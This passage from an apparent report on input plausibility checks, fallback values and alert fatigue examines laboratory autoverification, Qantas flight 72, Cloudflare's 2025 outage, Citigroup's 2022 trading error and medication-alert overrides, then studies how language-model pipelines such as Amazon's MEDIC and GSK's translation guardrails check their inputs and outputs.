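| Learned model, set to catch 95% of results needing review | 190 | 1,620 |
| Learned model, set to catch 97.5% | 100 | 2,710 |

The learned model beat the fixed rules on both measures under the study's own criteria for review. Choosing between the model's two settings is harder, because the stricter one adds about 11 needless holds for each wrong release it prevents. That may be worthwhile for a blood count that shows leukaemia but not for a routine check-up. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol also cite a system by Zhu and colleagues that combines fixed rules with machine-learning models.

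Laboratories can easily count the results they hold, but they have to review released results to find the wrong ones. In the trial of the thyroid system, two senior technologists reviewed 151 of the 4,540 released results and found no errors. With a sample that small, the true error rate could have been as high as 2%, or about 90 wrong releases.

Reviewers may also disagree about which results needed a hold. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* cites a study by Gül and colleagues in which seven reviewers checked results independently. Their agreement with the software's rules ranged from minimal to moderate.

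### The reading that came back

When no person can review a flag in time, safety depends on what the software does next. On 7 October 2008, a badly designed fallback injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously, on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the accident to one faulty data unit and a gap in the software that checked its readings.

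The readings were of angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. It is about 2 or 3 degrees in cruise. If it rises too far the wing loses lift, so the flight computers push the nose down. The A330 had three sensors for it, each with its own data unit, and the computers compared the three values 25 times a second. They normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2. If either of these strayed too far from the middle value of the three, ATSB explains, the computers went through three steps:

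1. They ignored the current readings and used the last accepted value for 1.2 seconds.
2. When that time ran out, they took the average of whatever sensors 1 and 2 were then reporting. They did not compare it with sensor 3 or limit how far it could jump.
3. They returned to normal operation.

A separate rule excluded a data unit for the rest of the flight if it disagreed with the others for more than one second.

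On flight 72, unit 1 began sending brief false readings of 50.6 degrees, labelled as valid. The first spike made the computers use the remembered value, but the spike lasted less than a second, so they did not stop using the unit. Another spike was under way when the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers averaged 50.6 with the correct 2.3 from sensor 2, got about 26 degrees and pushed the nose down. The aircraft dropped 650 feet, and the movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

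The comparison between sensors caught the first spike, which a range rule would have missed because 50.6 degrees was inside the permitted range. The harm came from accepting the next reading without testing it, even though sensors 2 and 3 were working and could have supplied a correct value throughout.

Airbus had added the remembered value as a safety improvement. Sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the aircraft, so air flowing at an angle can make both read wrongly at once. During a test flight in December 1991, their wrong readings agreed, so the computers rejected the correct sensor on the left. Airbus then redesigned the software. It made the computers take a fresh reading after 1.2 seconds, which it considered the longest that the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring. Airbus assessed the risk of spikes from a single unit and concluded that the new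 design could handle them. The same fault would not have significantly affected the A320 or A380, which had no remembered value.

There is also a good case for the design. It coped with single spikes, sudden jumps and slow drifts, and the ATSB knew of no other dive of this kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That rate was within the certification limit for a hazardous failure. The software also could not have commanded such a dive close to the ground.

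But the 28 million hours mainly reflect how rarely a data unit fails in this way. The ATSB found only three such failures in 128 million hours of operation, and one of them caused the dives on flight 72. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate, though they suggest that the fallback was much weaker against repeated spikes than its overall record implies.

Airbus gave crews a new procedure for switching off a faulty unit. When the same fault struck another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds and had no trouble with the controls. Airbus also redesigned the software and, according to ATSB (2011), added what it had learned about faulty input patterns to its guidance for designers.

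### A crash and a score of zero

A fallback can also be a default that nobody chose carefully. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had both a crash and a silent default, both involving a machine-learning model. The model scores each web request by how likely it is to come from a bot (an automated program), and website owners can use the scores to block bots. A file lists the features, or input variables, that the model uses. Cloudflare's systems rebuild this file every five minutes and send it to machines around the world (Cloudflare, 2025).

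That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file began to return duplicate rows. The file grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200, the most the software would accept. Engineers had set this limit to control memory use, but it also worked as a crude plausibility check. It correctly rejected the file, but nobody had planned properly for what should happen after a rejection.

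Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles each request, to a new one. The new proxy crashed, and visitors to the affected websites saw error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Rules for blocking bots treated zero as a sign of a bot, so websites with these rules would have blocked large numbers of real people. Websites on the old proxy that did not use the scores were unaffected.

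The crash did more damage that day than the silent default. It disrupted Cloudflare's main traffic for about three hours, in the company's worst outage since 2019. Engineers reduced the harm at 13:05 UTC by moving two other Cloudflare products, including its login service Access, to an earlier version of the proxy. A silent default can therefore be less harmful than a crash, especially if few users depend on the value it replaces.

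A score of zero is much harder to notice than the crash, which an automated test detected within three minutes. The zero looks like any other score, so people can't tell from it that the model had no usable inputs. If every customer had been on the old proxy, website owners might have spent far longer working out why visitors were disappearing. Cloudflare doesn't say how many real people its customers blocked.

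The Mayo Clinic's laboratory had a less noticeable failure of this kind. The software did not recognise a new analyser's message for burst red cells, so for three tests it released results it should have held. Titus reports that the laboratory discovered the fault only when a technologist noticed one of these results.

An obvious crash can still be hard to explain. The new proxy's error message showed an unhandled error, with no mention of an oversized file. Because only part of the database had changed at first, good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside measurements, describes the same service working at 11:35, failing at 11:40 and working again at 11:45. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, and more than two hours passed before they focused on restoring an earlier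 file.

As a fallback, some customers sent visitors straight to their own servers from about 11:48, which brought their websites back but removed Cloudflare's protection against bots. When the social network X did this, ThousandEyes measured the network delay from Tokyo rising from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. For a website that people mainly read, these drawbacks are minor compared with the benefit of staying online, but a bank under attack might reasonably prefer to stay offline.

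If a Cloudflare machine cannot read a new file, it now keeps using the last good one. If it has no good file, it either runs with reduced functions or refuses traffic, depending on what engineers chose in advance for that service. For bot detection, they chose to let traffic through. Cloudflare also now releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise, so a similar fault should reach only a small share of traffic. A new company rule requires each service to check that the systems it depends on are in the expected state before it processes anything.

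Keeping the last good file is the same idea as the A330's remembered value, but a list of model features stays useful for much longer than an angle-of-attack reading. The list still becomes less useful as bots change their tactics. Every fallback value therefore needs an age limit and a rule for what happens when the value reaches that limit.

### Back on the ward

For the deterioration model, the right response depends on which input failed the check. If an adult's height is flagged, the model can safely use last year's value. An old weight is not safe for calculating a drug dose, because a wrong dose can kill, and a nurse can usually weigh the patient again.

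A flagged potassium result is harder to handle. Suppose the result is 6.8 mmol/L and the last accepted one, from six hours ago, was 4.2. If the model uses 4.2 and the new result is real, it will report a low risk just as the patient becomes dangerously ill. Substituting a typical normal value would have the same effect. A fallback value is usually the worst choice for an input whose sudden changes the model is meant to detect.

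The laboratory can warn the ward and ask for a new sample, and meanwhile the software can run the model with both values. If the alert threshold is 0.4 and the two risk scores are 0.5 and 0.6, the nurse should get an alert whichever value is correct. If the scores are 0.2 and 0.6, the decision depends on the suspect result, and the nurse needs to see both scores and why they differ. Running the model twice takes almost no extra computing time, but this approach becomes unwieldy when several inputs are in doubt.

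A sudden rise in flags calls for a different response. If the check normally flags 2% of potassium results and flags 30% in one hour, the likely cause is a changed unit or a faulty analyser, and redrawing blood from every patient would waste time. The model should abstain for the whole hospital and display "no score". The wards should go back to their usual observations until engineers have repaired the feed. When the feed returns, the software should test the first new results as usual before the model uses them.

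## What false alarms cost the people who handle them

When a correct potassium result fails a check, a technician spends time reviewing it, the ward gets it late, and a nurse may draw the patient's blood again unnecessarily. If this happens often, staff start dismissing flags without reading them, including those for real errors.

In the example of a laboratory with 2,000 samples a day, a 50% limit on creatinine raised about 85 false alarms for each mislabelled sample it found. If a technician needs five minutes per flag, that is about seven hours of wasted work for each error found. If the laboratory asked for a new sample every time, about 85 patients would have a needless blood draw.

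Measured values are scarcer. Autoverification saved 18 minutes on outpatient clotting results in Bangkok, which roughly indicates how much delay human review adds. The Mayo Clinic avoided 708 repeat samples, which roughly indicates how many extra blood draws a single rule can cause. Repeats are also common outside the laboratory. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors answered 283 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease (23%) by choosing "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". Some of the first readings may have been wrong, so some of the repeats may have been useful, and a second cuff reading is much less of a burden than a second blood sample.

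### How often people dismiss warnings

The best evidence on dismissed warnings comes from drug-order alerts, which flag a risky dose, an allergy or a harmful combination of drugs for a doctor or pharmacist. A dose alert works much like a plausibility check with a soft limit.

People override most medication alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of warnings about drug combinations and found a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports 850,672 medication alerts in Canadian hospital records for 2023, or about 2,300 a day, and staff overrode 98% of them.

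Many of these overrides are correct. According to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), evaluators judged between 43.9% and 88.8% of dose alert overrides to be appropriate. So if doctors override 80 of 100 dose alerts, between 9 and 45 of those overrides are mistakes. The range is even wider for drug combinations, since O'Sullivan and colleagues found studies in which 3.2% of overrides were inappropriate and others in which more than 90% were. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* reports that most of one system's alerts were correct in content, but many did not matter for the patient concerned.

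Clinicians often choose which alerts to override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of them. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken these painkillers before, and the published counts imply that they overrode about 4% of the rest. They probably reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again. If they had dismissed alerts by reflex, the two rates would not differ so much.

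Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, argue for this reason that a high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings because there are too many of them or because too few are relevant. Of the 22 systematic reviews they examined, only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, as the number of alerts, and only three reported inappropriate overrides. They recommend looking instead for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The painkiller study did not assess whether each response was appropriate, so it can't fully apply this test. But acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024, which gives no sign of growing fatigue.

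### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

Alert fatigue seems to have contributed to an overdose in 2013 at a children's hospital run by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Pablo Garcia, aged 16, was in hospital for a colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease and took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. Salber (2015), in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, explains that a pharmacist asked the doctor to change her order to 160 mg, or one tablet. The doctor typed 160, but the software had kept the unit from the earlier order, which was milligrams per kilogram. At Garcia's weight, the new order came to 38½ tablets.

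A doctor dismissed a software alert about a 39-fold overdose, and a pharmacist then did the same. In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician who investigated the case for a book, says the institution's doctors received about 30,000 alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, adds that the system did not distinguish serious errors from minor ones, so the overdose got no more emphasis than a trivial discrepancy.

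Both of these limits were soft. Wachter mentions no hard limit on the dose, and nothing stopped the order. He describes what followed in a Lean Blog interview, *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015). A robot packed the tablets, where a technician pouring them from a jar would probably have stopped to ask. The nurse thought the order was strange, but she relied on the barcode scanner to check whether it was right. The scanner was the strictest check in the chain, but it only compared the tablets with the order and did not test whether the order made sense. It therefore enforced the wrong dose, prompting her for 38 more tablets after she scanned the first.

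Garcia had a seizure, stopped breathing and spent about an extra week in intensive care, but survived. The number of alerts only partly explains what happened. The nurse was working on an unfamiliar ward, and according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), she decided against asking the head nurse, who was busy.

Even a sharp cut in the number of alerts might not prevent harm if staff do not have to act on those that remain. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a woman whose list of home medicines gave her dose of digoxin, a heart drug, as 0.0625 with no unit. The order that reached her rehabilitation centre was for 625 micrograms instead of 62. The pharmacist saw a warning that this exceeded the maximum daily dose, overrode it, and did not call the doctor, although hospital policy required it. The patient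 received ten times the intended dose and died.

### Seven hundred and eleven warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created 349 orders worth $444 billion in total.

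The trader then checked the basket's value in a single field. The price feed for that field was down, and the software had used −1 as the price, so the field displayed −58,000,000. This was the number the trader expected for a sale, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). Like Cloudflare's bot score of zero, the fallback value looked like real data.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) attributes 65 of them to hard limits and the rest to soft ones. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the full list.

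| Limit in the order software | Kind | Set at | Effect that morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | Hard | $2 billion | Together with the next limit, stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Shares in one order | Hard | 200 million | As above |
| Value of one order | Soft | $50 million | Overridden |
| Order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | Soft | 30% | Overridden |
| Value of the whole basket | Soft | $100 million | Overridden |
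| Value of the whole basket | Hard | None in London | None |

Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the whole basket from 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled every order. The soft limit on the basket did trigger, but because of the missing market data, its message showed only that the software could not find the basket's value.

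One more box showed the total of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm them. Further controls blocked or suspended most of these orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after placing the order. A broad index of European shares briefly fell by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million for failings in its controls.

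The regulators criticised a pop-up that traders could easily click through, so this case is better evidence about how warnings are displayed than about habit. But the last box had none of the pop-up's faults. It showed a single accurate number, more than 3,000 times the intended one, and the trader still approved it. A clear message helps only if the person reads it, and by then the trader had already seen a value that looked right.

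### Whose correct values look wrong

False alarms mostly affect people whose correct values are unusual. A growing child's alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme made in bone and liver, can be several times the adult limit. Haemoglobin normally falls during pregnancy because the fluid part of the blood increases faster than the red cells, and a check for diluted samples might wrongly flag this as contamination. A premature baby may weigh less than 1 kg, and some adults weigh more than 250 kg. Garcia's apparent weight of 38.5 kg was far below the usual range for a boy of 16, so a rule comparing weight with age could have flagged it, although it was the only correct number in his order.

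A low overall false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group of patients. Suppose a check is run on correct values from 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have a condition that makes their values unusual. If the check flags 30% of those 200 and 0.5% of everyone else, it raises 60 false alarms in the small group and 49 in the large one. Its overall specificity is still 98.9%. But if the AI model abstains whenever an input is flagged, 60 of the 200 patients with the condition get no score, and they may be the ones who most need it.

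Researchers seem to have rarely measured this harm directly. The closest evidence comes from the weight rules that Murtha and colleagues cite and from Kampfrath's kidney wards, but neither involved a check that withheld an AI model's prediction, so the size of the harm is unknown. A hospital can find out how unevenly its own false alarms affect patients by counting them separately for children, pregnant women, dialysis patients and people at the extremes of weight. Some groups will be too small for a reliable rate, so staff may have to read those cases one by one.

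Separate limits for age and pregnancy remove some of these alarms. The software can also record that someone has confirmed an unusual value. HealthExec's *Study examines negative consequences of EHR alert fatigue* describes a two-year-old with a recorded antibiotic allergy. In one month, hospital staff overrode more than 100 alerts about possible cross-reactions. The case report links the boy's complications to these alerts, which had no good evidence behind them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses notes that a patient has tolerated the drug to look for such alerts. Similarly, once someone confirms a weight of 260 kg, the software could stop flagging it at every visit. Confirmations should expire, though, or a careless one could keep a wrong value from being flagged for as long as Alexander Reid's false height stayed in his record.

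Unusual patients also make staff more willing to believe wrong values. Garcia's nurse wondered whether the 39 tablets were part of a research programme, which was reasonable in a hospital that treats rare diseases. Salber adds that Garcia's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

### Reducing the load

Wachter recommends reviewing alerts one by one and removing those that people always dismiss, because every needless alert makes the next one easier to ignore. Some needless alerts are faulty and can be fixed without reducing safety. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one that was meant for doctors admitting a patient to hospital but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

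Removing a working rule is riskier, because people may be wrong to dismiss its warnings. In one study that Ray and colleagues discuss, warnings about drug combinations had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Making the danger clearer might help more than making those warnings rarer. Filters can also hide real alarms. At Citigroup, one monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team raised the problem only after the trader had cancelled the trade.

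Another option is to interrupt people only for serious problems. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives results for a hospital that sorts its alerts into three levels:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

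Reminders made up 42% of the alerts and about 1% of the interceptions, so the hospital could show them less intrusively and lose few interceptions. The table doesn't prove that the levels changed anyone's behaviour, because the hospital gave the most serious problems the strictest level. It also doesn't show how many of the intercepted prescriptions were wrong. The system in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* shows some kinds of alert only when a doctor presses a button. That suits minor doubts about an input, but a doctor who doesn't suspect a potassium result is wrong has no reason to press the button.

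Hard limits work without anyone's attention, which is why they stopped more than half of the Citigroup basket by value. They should block only impossible or plainly intolerable values, so they can catch only some errors. Eleven days after the trade, Citigroup gave its London desk the $4 billion basket limit. That limit would have stopped the $444 billion basket but would still allow one 60 times larger than the trader intended. Citigroup also cut the hard limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. Soft limits still have to catch errors below these levels, as they do on infusion pumps.

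The wording of a soft warning therefore matters. For Garcia's order, "38½ tablets; usual dose 1 tablet; check mg against mg/kg" would have shown the doctor the likely mistake as well as the number. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* lists poor visual design among the causes of overrides, along with low clinical relevance and inconsistent drug databases. This is weaker evidence than a trial comparing two versions of the same warning, and the Citigroup trader's last click is a reason not to expect too much from better wording.

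Hospitals can judge these changes by recording how often each rule leads to a correction. Suppose one rule on body weight raises 400 flags a month and staff correct 12 of the values, while another raises 200 and staff correct 90. The first rule is right at least 3% of the time and the second at least 45%. The first is the obvious one to improve, though it may still be worth keeping if the 12 errors it caught would have led to dangerous doses.

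These records are easier to interpret for an input check than for most drug alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common override reasons such as "will monitor" revealed little about why people had dismissed a warning. With a flagged weight, a nurse can find out whether the value was wrong by weighing the patient again. Staff should recheck a random sample of dismissed flags in this way, since a value that nobody corrected may still be wrong. The sample also provides the baseline that Ray and colleagues recommend. If staff once corrected 90% of the wrong values that the check flagged and now correct 60%, they are probably paying less attention, even if the override rate has barely changed.

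## Checking what goes into a language model

A range rule needs a number in a field, but the input to a language model is often text, such as a referral letter or a prescription. Software first has to find the values in the text and copy them into fields. This step, called extraction, can introduce errors.

Suppose a letter reads: "Weight 154 lb. Potassium 6.8 on arrival, sample haemolysed, repeat 4.1. Mother on dialysis." A doctor would understand that the patient weighs 70 kg and has a potassium of 4.1. Extraction software might instead copy the 6.8, record the weight as 154 kg, or list the patient as being on dialysis. Pipelines for text usually have four steps:

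| Step | What happens to the letter | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Software copies values, units and times into fixed fields | It copies 6.8 instead of 4.1 |
| Rules on the fields | Software tests each value as if someone had typed it | 6.8 is a possible potassium, so it passes |
| Model | The model uses the fields to write advice or estimate a risk | It makes a mistake with correct fields |
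| Rules on the result | Software tests the answer, for example against a maximum dose | A wrong answer looks ordinary |

A comparison with last month's weight would reveal the 154 kg error. The other two mistakes are harder to catch because they are consistent with each other. Kidney failure raises potassium, so a rule that compared the two fields would not flag them.

One safeguard is to make the extraction software quote the words it took each value from, and to check that those words appear in the letter. This would catch an invented value but not the 6.8, which is in the letter. However, a person who saw "6.8 on arrival, sample haemolysed" beside the flag would spot the problem immediately. Reviewers should still read the original text before they order another blood sample, because the mistake may be in the extraction rather than the sample.

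### Whether models notice bad input

These rules matter more because language models often fail to flag implausible input themselves. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 300 fictional patient cases, each containing one invented detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The models elaborated on the invented detail in 50 to 82% of cases, depending on the model.

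The team then added a single line to the prompt reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. The average rate fell from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to give their most probable answer made no significant difference. A caution like this might also make a model doubt real but rare findings, but the rates above do not measure that effect.

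Those models are now old, but a test from mid-2026 found the same weakness. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models, including GPT-4o and the newer Claude Opus 4.5. Forty-five questions contained something invented, such as a type of brace that does not exist. The models described a non-existent appliance as if it were real in 98 of their 225 answers to those questions (44%).

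Allaf and Ozcan also counted answers that could change a patient's treatment, for example by describing a made-up protocol. This happened in 26.7% of answers to questions with an invented element and 1.8% of answers to other questions. The gap is partly due to the definition, since most of these errors could occur only where the question contained an invention. The five models had similar rates, and no pair differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, so Claude Opus 4.5 was not clearly safer than GPT-4o. The strongest models of late 2026 were not tested and may do better. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models tended to accept less medical misinformation, with exceptions, and that models accepted more of it when the text appealed to an authority.

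An invented blood test is easy to catch without a language model, because a laboratory has a list of the tests it offers. The same is true of some more ordinary errors, such as a mismatch in the patient's identity, which a rule that compares two patient numbers would catch. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) cites an experiment by Klang and colleagues in which six models made 1.2 million requests to health-record software and often failed to notice this kind of mismatch.

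Errors that depend on the patient's circumstances are harder to list, and models also do poorly on them without special training. *MedGuardBench* (2026) tested how well general models, medical models and guardrails (models that screen questions and answers for danger) could judge whether something was safe for a particular patient. Removing the patient's details hardly changed the models' accuracy, so the models had barely used them. Guardrails trained with those details were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate than ones trained the same way without them, and raised far fewer false alarms.

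### Prescription directions at Amazon Pharmacy

MEDIC, a system built for Amazon Pharmacy, puts most of its checks outside the language model. Prescribers send directions in abbreviations and free text, and a technician retypes them in standard wording for the patient. A pharmacist then checks the result and returns any errors for correction, which the pharmacy counts as near misses. MEDIC suggests the wording to the technician. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe three stages:

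1. Hundreds of rules expand abbreviations and correct spelling.
2. A small language model, DistilBERT, labels the parts of the direction. In "take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain", these are the verb, dose, route, frequency and extra information.
3. Pharmacy rules fill some gaps from a drug catalogue, put the parts in order and run five guardrails.

The team trained the second stage to copy what the prescriber wrote, including mistakes. If the extraction model silently corrected "apply one tablet" to "take one tablet", the later rules would have nothing to flag, even if the prescriber's real mistake was choosing the wrong drug.

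MEDIC makes no suggestion if any of the guardrails is triggered:

| Guardrail | A direction that could trigger it |
|---|---|
| A part conflicts with the drug catalogue | "Apply" for a tablet |
| A part has more than one value | "One tablet in the morning and two at bedtime" |
| There is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs one | "One tablet by mouth daily" |
| There is no frequency | "Take one tablet by mouth" |
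| A tablet or capsule has no dose | "Take by mouth daily" |

These rules mostly test whether the direction is complete and consistent. Pais and colleagues give the example of methotrexate, which can kill a patient who takes a weekly dose every day. "Take 20 mg by mouth once daily" gives one value for each part of the direction, so only the catalogue rule could stop it, and the catalogue does not list a frequency for every drug.

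MEDIC's other function can catch this error if the technician made it. As the technician types, it extracts the parts of the prescriber's text and of the technician's version, compares them, and warns of any difference. But if the prescriber wrote "daily" by mistake, the two versions agree, and the pharmacist has to notice the error.

In a test on 795 past errors, this comparison flagged 95.1%. Pharmacists had already caught all 795, so the test leaves out errors they missed. It also included no correct directions, so it measured sensitivity but not specificity. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that the live results differed from this, but give no live figure.

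The extraction made six mistakes among 160,484 labelled items in 10,000 test directions. However, the team had generated these directions by the same method as the training data, recombining phrases from 1,000 real prescriptions, and real prescribers may write things that no recombination would produce. MEDIC also handles only directions with a single value for each part. More than 98% of directions are like this, but the rest are more prone to error.

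### How much the guardrails contributed

Reviewers compared MEDIC with two other systems on 1,200 real prescriptions, counting suggestions that would have caused a near miss if a technician had used them. T5, a small language model trained on 1.5 million past prescriptions to write the whole direction itself, produced 1.51 times as many such suggestions as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31). Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model from 2023 that had ten examples in its prompt, produced 4.38 times as many as MEDIC (3.13 to 6.64).

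MEDIC made fewer errors than T5 only because its guardrails stopped it from making suggestions for about 20% of the prescriptions. On the other 80%, T5 made only 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. For every 100 errors MEDIC made, T5 made about 58 on the same prescriptions and 151 in total, so about 93 of T5's errors were on the 20% for which MEDIC made no suggestion. T5's error rate on those prescriptions was therefore roughly six times its rate on the rest. This estimate is rough because Amazon rounded the shares to the nearest 20% for confidentiality.

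The guardrails were evidently good at finding the difficult prescriptions. The figures also suggest that T5 behind MEDIC's guardrails might have beaten both systems, a combination Pais and colleagues do not report. But the comparison counts a blocked suggestion as no error, even though a technician then types the direction by hand and may get it wrong.

The advantage over Claude 2.1 depended less on the guardrails. Even where MEDIC made a suggestion, Claude 2.1 made 4.36 times as many errors that pharmacists considered clinically severe. In one case it added a bedtime dose of insulin. The comparison is weak evidence about current models, and Claude 2.1 did not have MEDIC's drug catalogue. Claude and two other general models gave better answers to a few sample prescriptions when the team added catalogue details to their prompts.

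Amazon then used MEDIC in its live pharmacy, where near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26 to 40%). This fall cannot be attributed to the guardrails alone, because MEDIC replaced an older system that already combined rules with machine learning, and it introduced the extraction, catalogue, guardrails and typing warnings at the same time. MEDIC made suggestions for 18.3% more prescriptions than the old system, so the improvement did not come from withholding suggestions more often. But the evaluation only compared results before and after the change, and a fall in near misses is not direct evidence of less harm to patients.

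### Wrong documents and invented drugs

Drug companies must collect reports of suspected side effects, many of them in other languages. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024 preprint; journal version 2025) describes a language model trained to translate Japanese reports sent to the drug company GSK into English. Experts reviewed 210 of the translations and found errors in drug names in 59% and errors in side effects in 66%.

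The first guardrail runs before translation and sets aside documents that do not look like side-effect reports. The model converts each document into a list of numbers, and the software measures how far this list is from the lists for the most similar reports in the training data. If the distance is above a chosen limit, the software can discard the document or send it to a person. COMPOSER's test for unfamiliar patients uses the same principle.

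The team planted 25 unsuitable documents, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports in a realistic format. The AUC was 0.80, which is too low for automatic rejection when most incoming documents are presumably genuine. A completeness rule could help. GSK accepts a report only if it identifies a reporter, a patient, a suspected reaction and a GSK product. Many Wikipedia articles would fail that test, but a convincing report about the wrong patient would pass both checks.

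Another guardrail compares the drug names in the Japanese text with those in the translation, using dictionaries that link brand names to generic ones. It stops any translation where a drug name appears in only one of the two texts. In a random sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug name the model had invented, but 20 cases are too few to show that it always will. It can miss misspellings, particularly if the translation also contains the correct spelling. The same comparison for side effects left many terms unmatched even in human translations, so it would raise many false alarms. Because this guardrail only compares the translation with the original, it would not catch a wrong drug name that was already in the original report.

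Hakim and colleagues also tried using the model's uncertainty about each word to flag possible errors. More accurate translations tended to have higher uncertainty, the opposite of what a reviewer would need. The team suggests that the model may be overconfident in the cases it gets wrong. At Amazon, T5's confidence scores were also misleadingly high for difficult prescriptions. A pipeline should not use a model's confidence as a plausibility check until someone has tested it against known errors.

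### A second model as the checker

Language models can also do the checking, though GPT-4 did worse than health workers in an early test. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a study in which Spies and colleagues asked GPT-4, then a new model, to tell real blood results from ones with simulated contamination with infusion fluid. Eight health workers with varied training were 73 to 80% accurate on the same task. GPT-4 was 57 to 71% accurate when the fluid was salt water and 57% accurate when it also contained sugar.

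The sugar should have made the task easier, because fluid with 5% dextrose contains about 278 mmol of glucose per litre. A sample that is one-tenth fluid therefore gains nearly 28 mmol/L, several times the normal level. A delta check on glucose would flag that rise, but it would also flag some patients with uncontrolled diabetes. Neither the workers' stated confidence nor GPT-4's indicated who was right. Current models would probably score higher, but a hospital would still have to compare them with the specialised detectors.

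Results are better when the model helps a person. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested a model as an assistant for checking prescriptions in 16 specialties. According to Wu and colleagues, pharmacists who used it detected 1.5 times as many errors capable of serious harm as pharmacists working alone. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* adds that pharmacists using the model did better than the model alone.

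*Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues, September 2026) describes CLEAR-Med, which combines two models with fixed checks to answer researchers' questions about 532 newborns with brain injury from lack of oxygen. One language model turns the question into a database query, runs it and drafts an answer. Fixed rules then check the query, arithmetic, units, ranges and denominators.

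A wrong denominator often gives a believable answer. Suppose 200 babies received a treatment, doctors recorded outcomes for 150, and 90 of those were normal. The rate of normal outcomes is 60% among babies with a known outcome but 45% among all those treated. No range rule could identify which figure the researcher wanted.

If the draft passes the fixed rules, a model from another company reviews it and can accept it, ask for one repair or abstain. It cannot overrule a failed rule or write in a new number. A repair runs a new query, which goes through all the checks again, and a second failure ends in abstention. Dehkalani and colleagues prove that no answer can break a rule the software checks correctly, but the proof does not cover mistakes that no rule describes.

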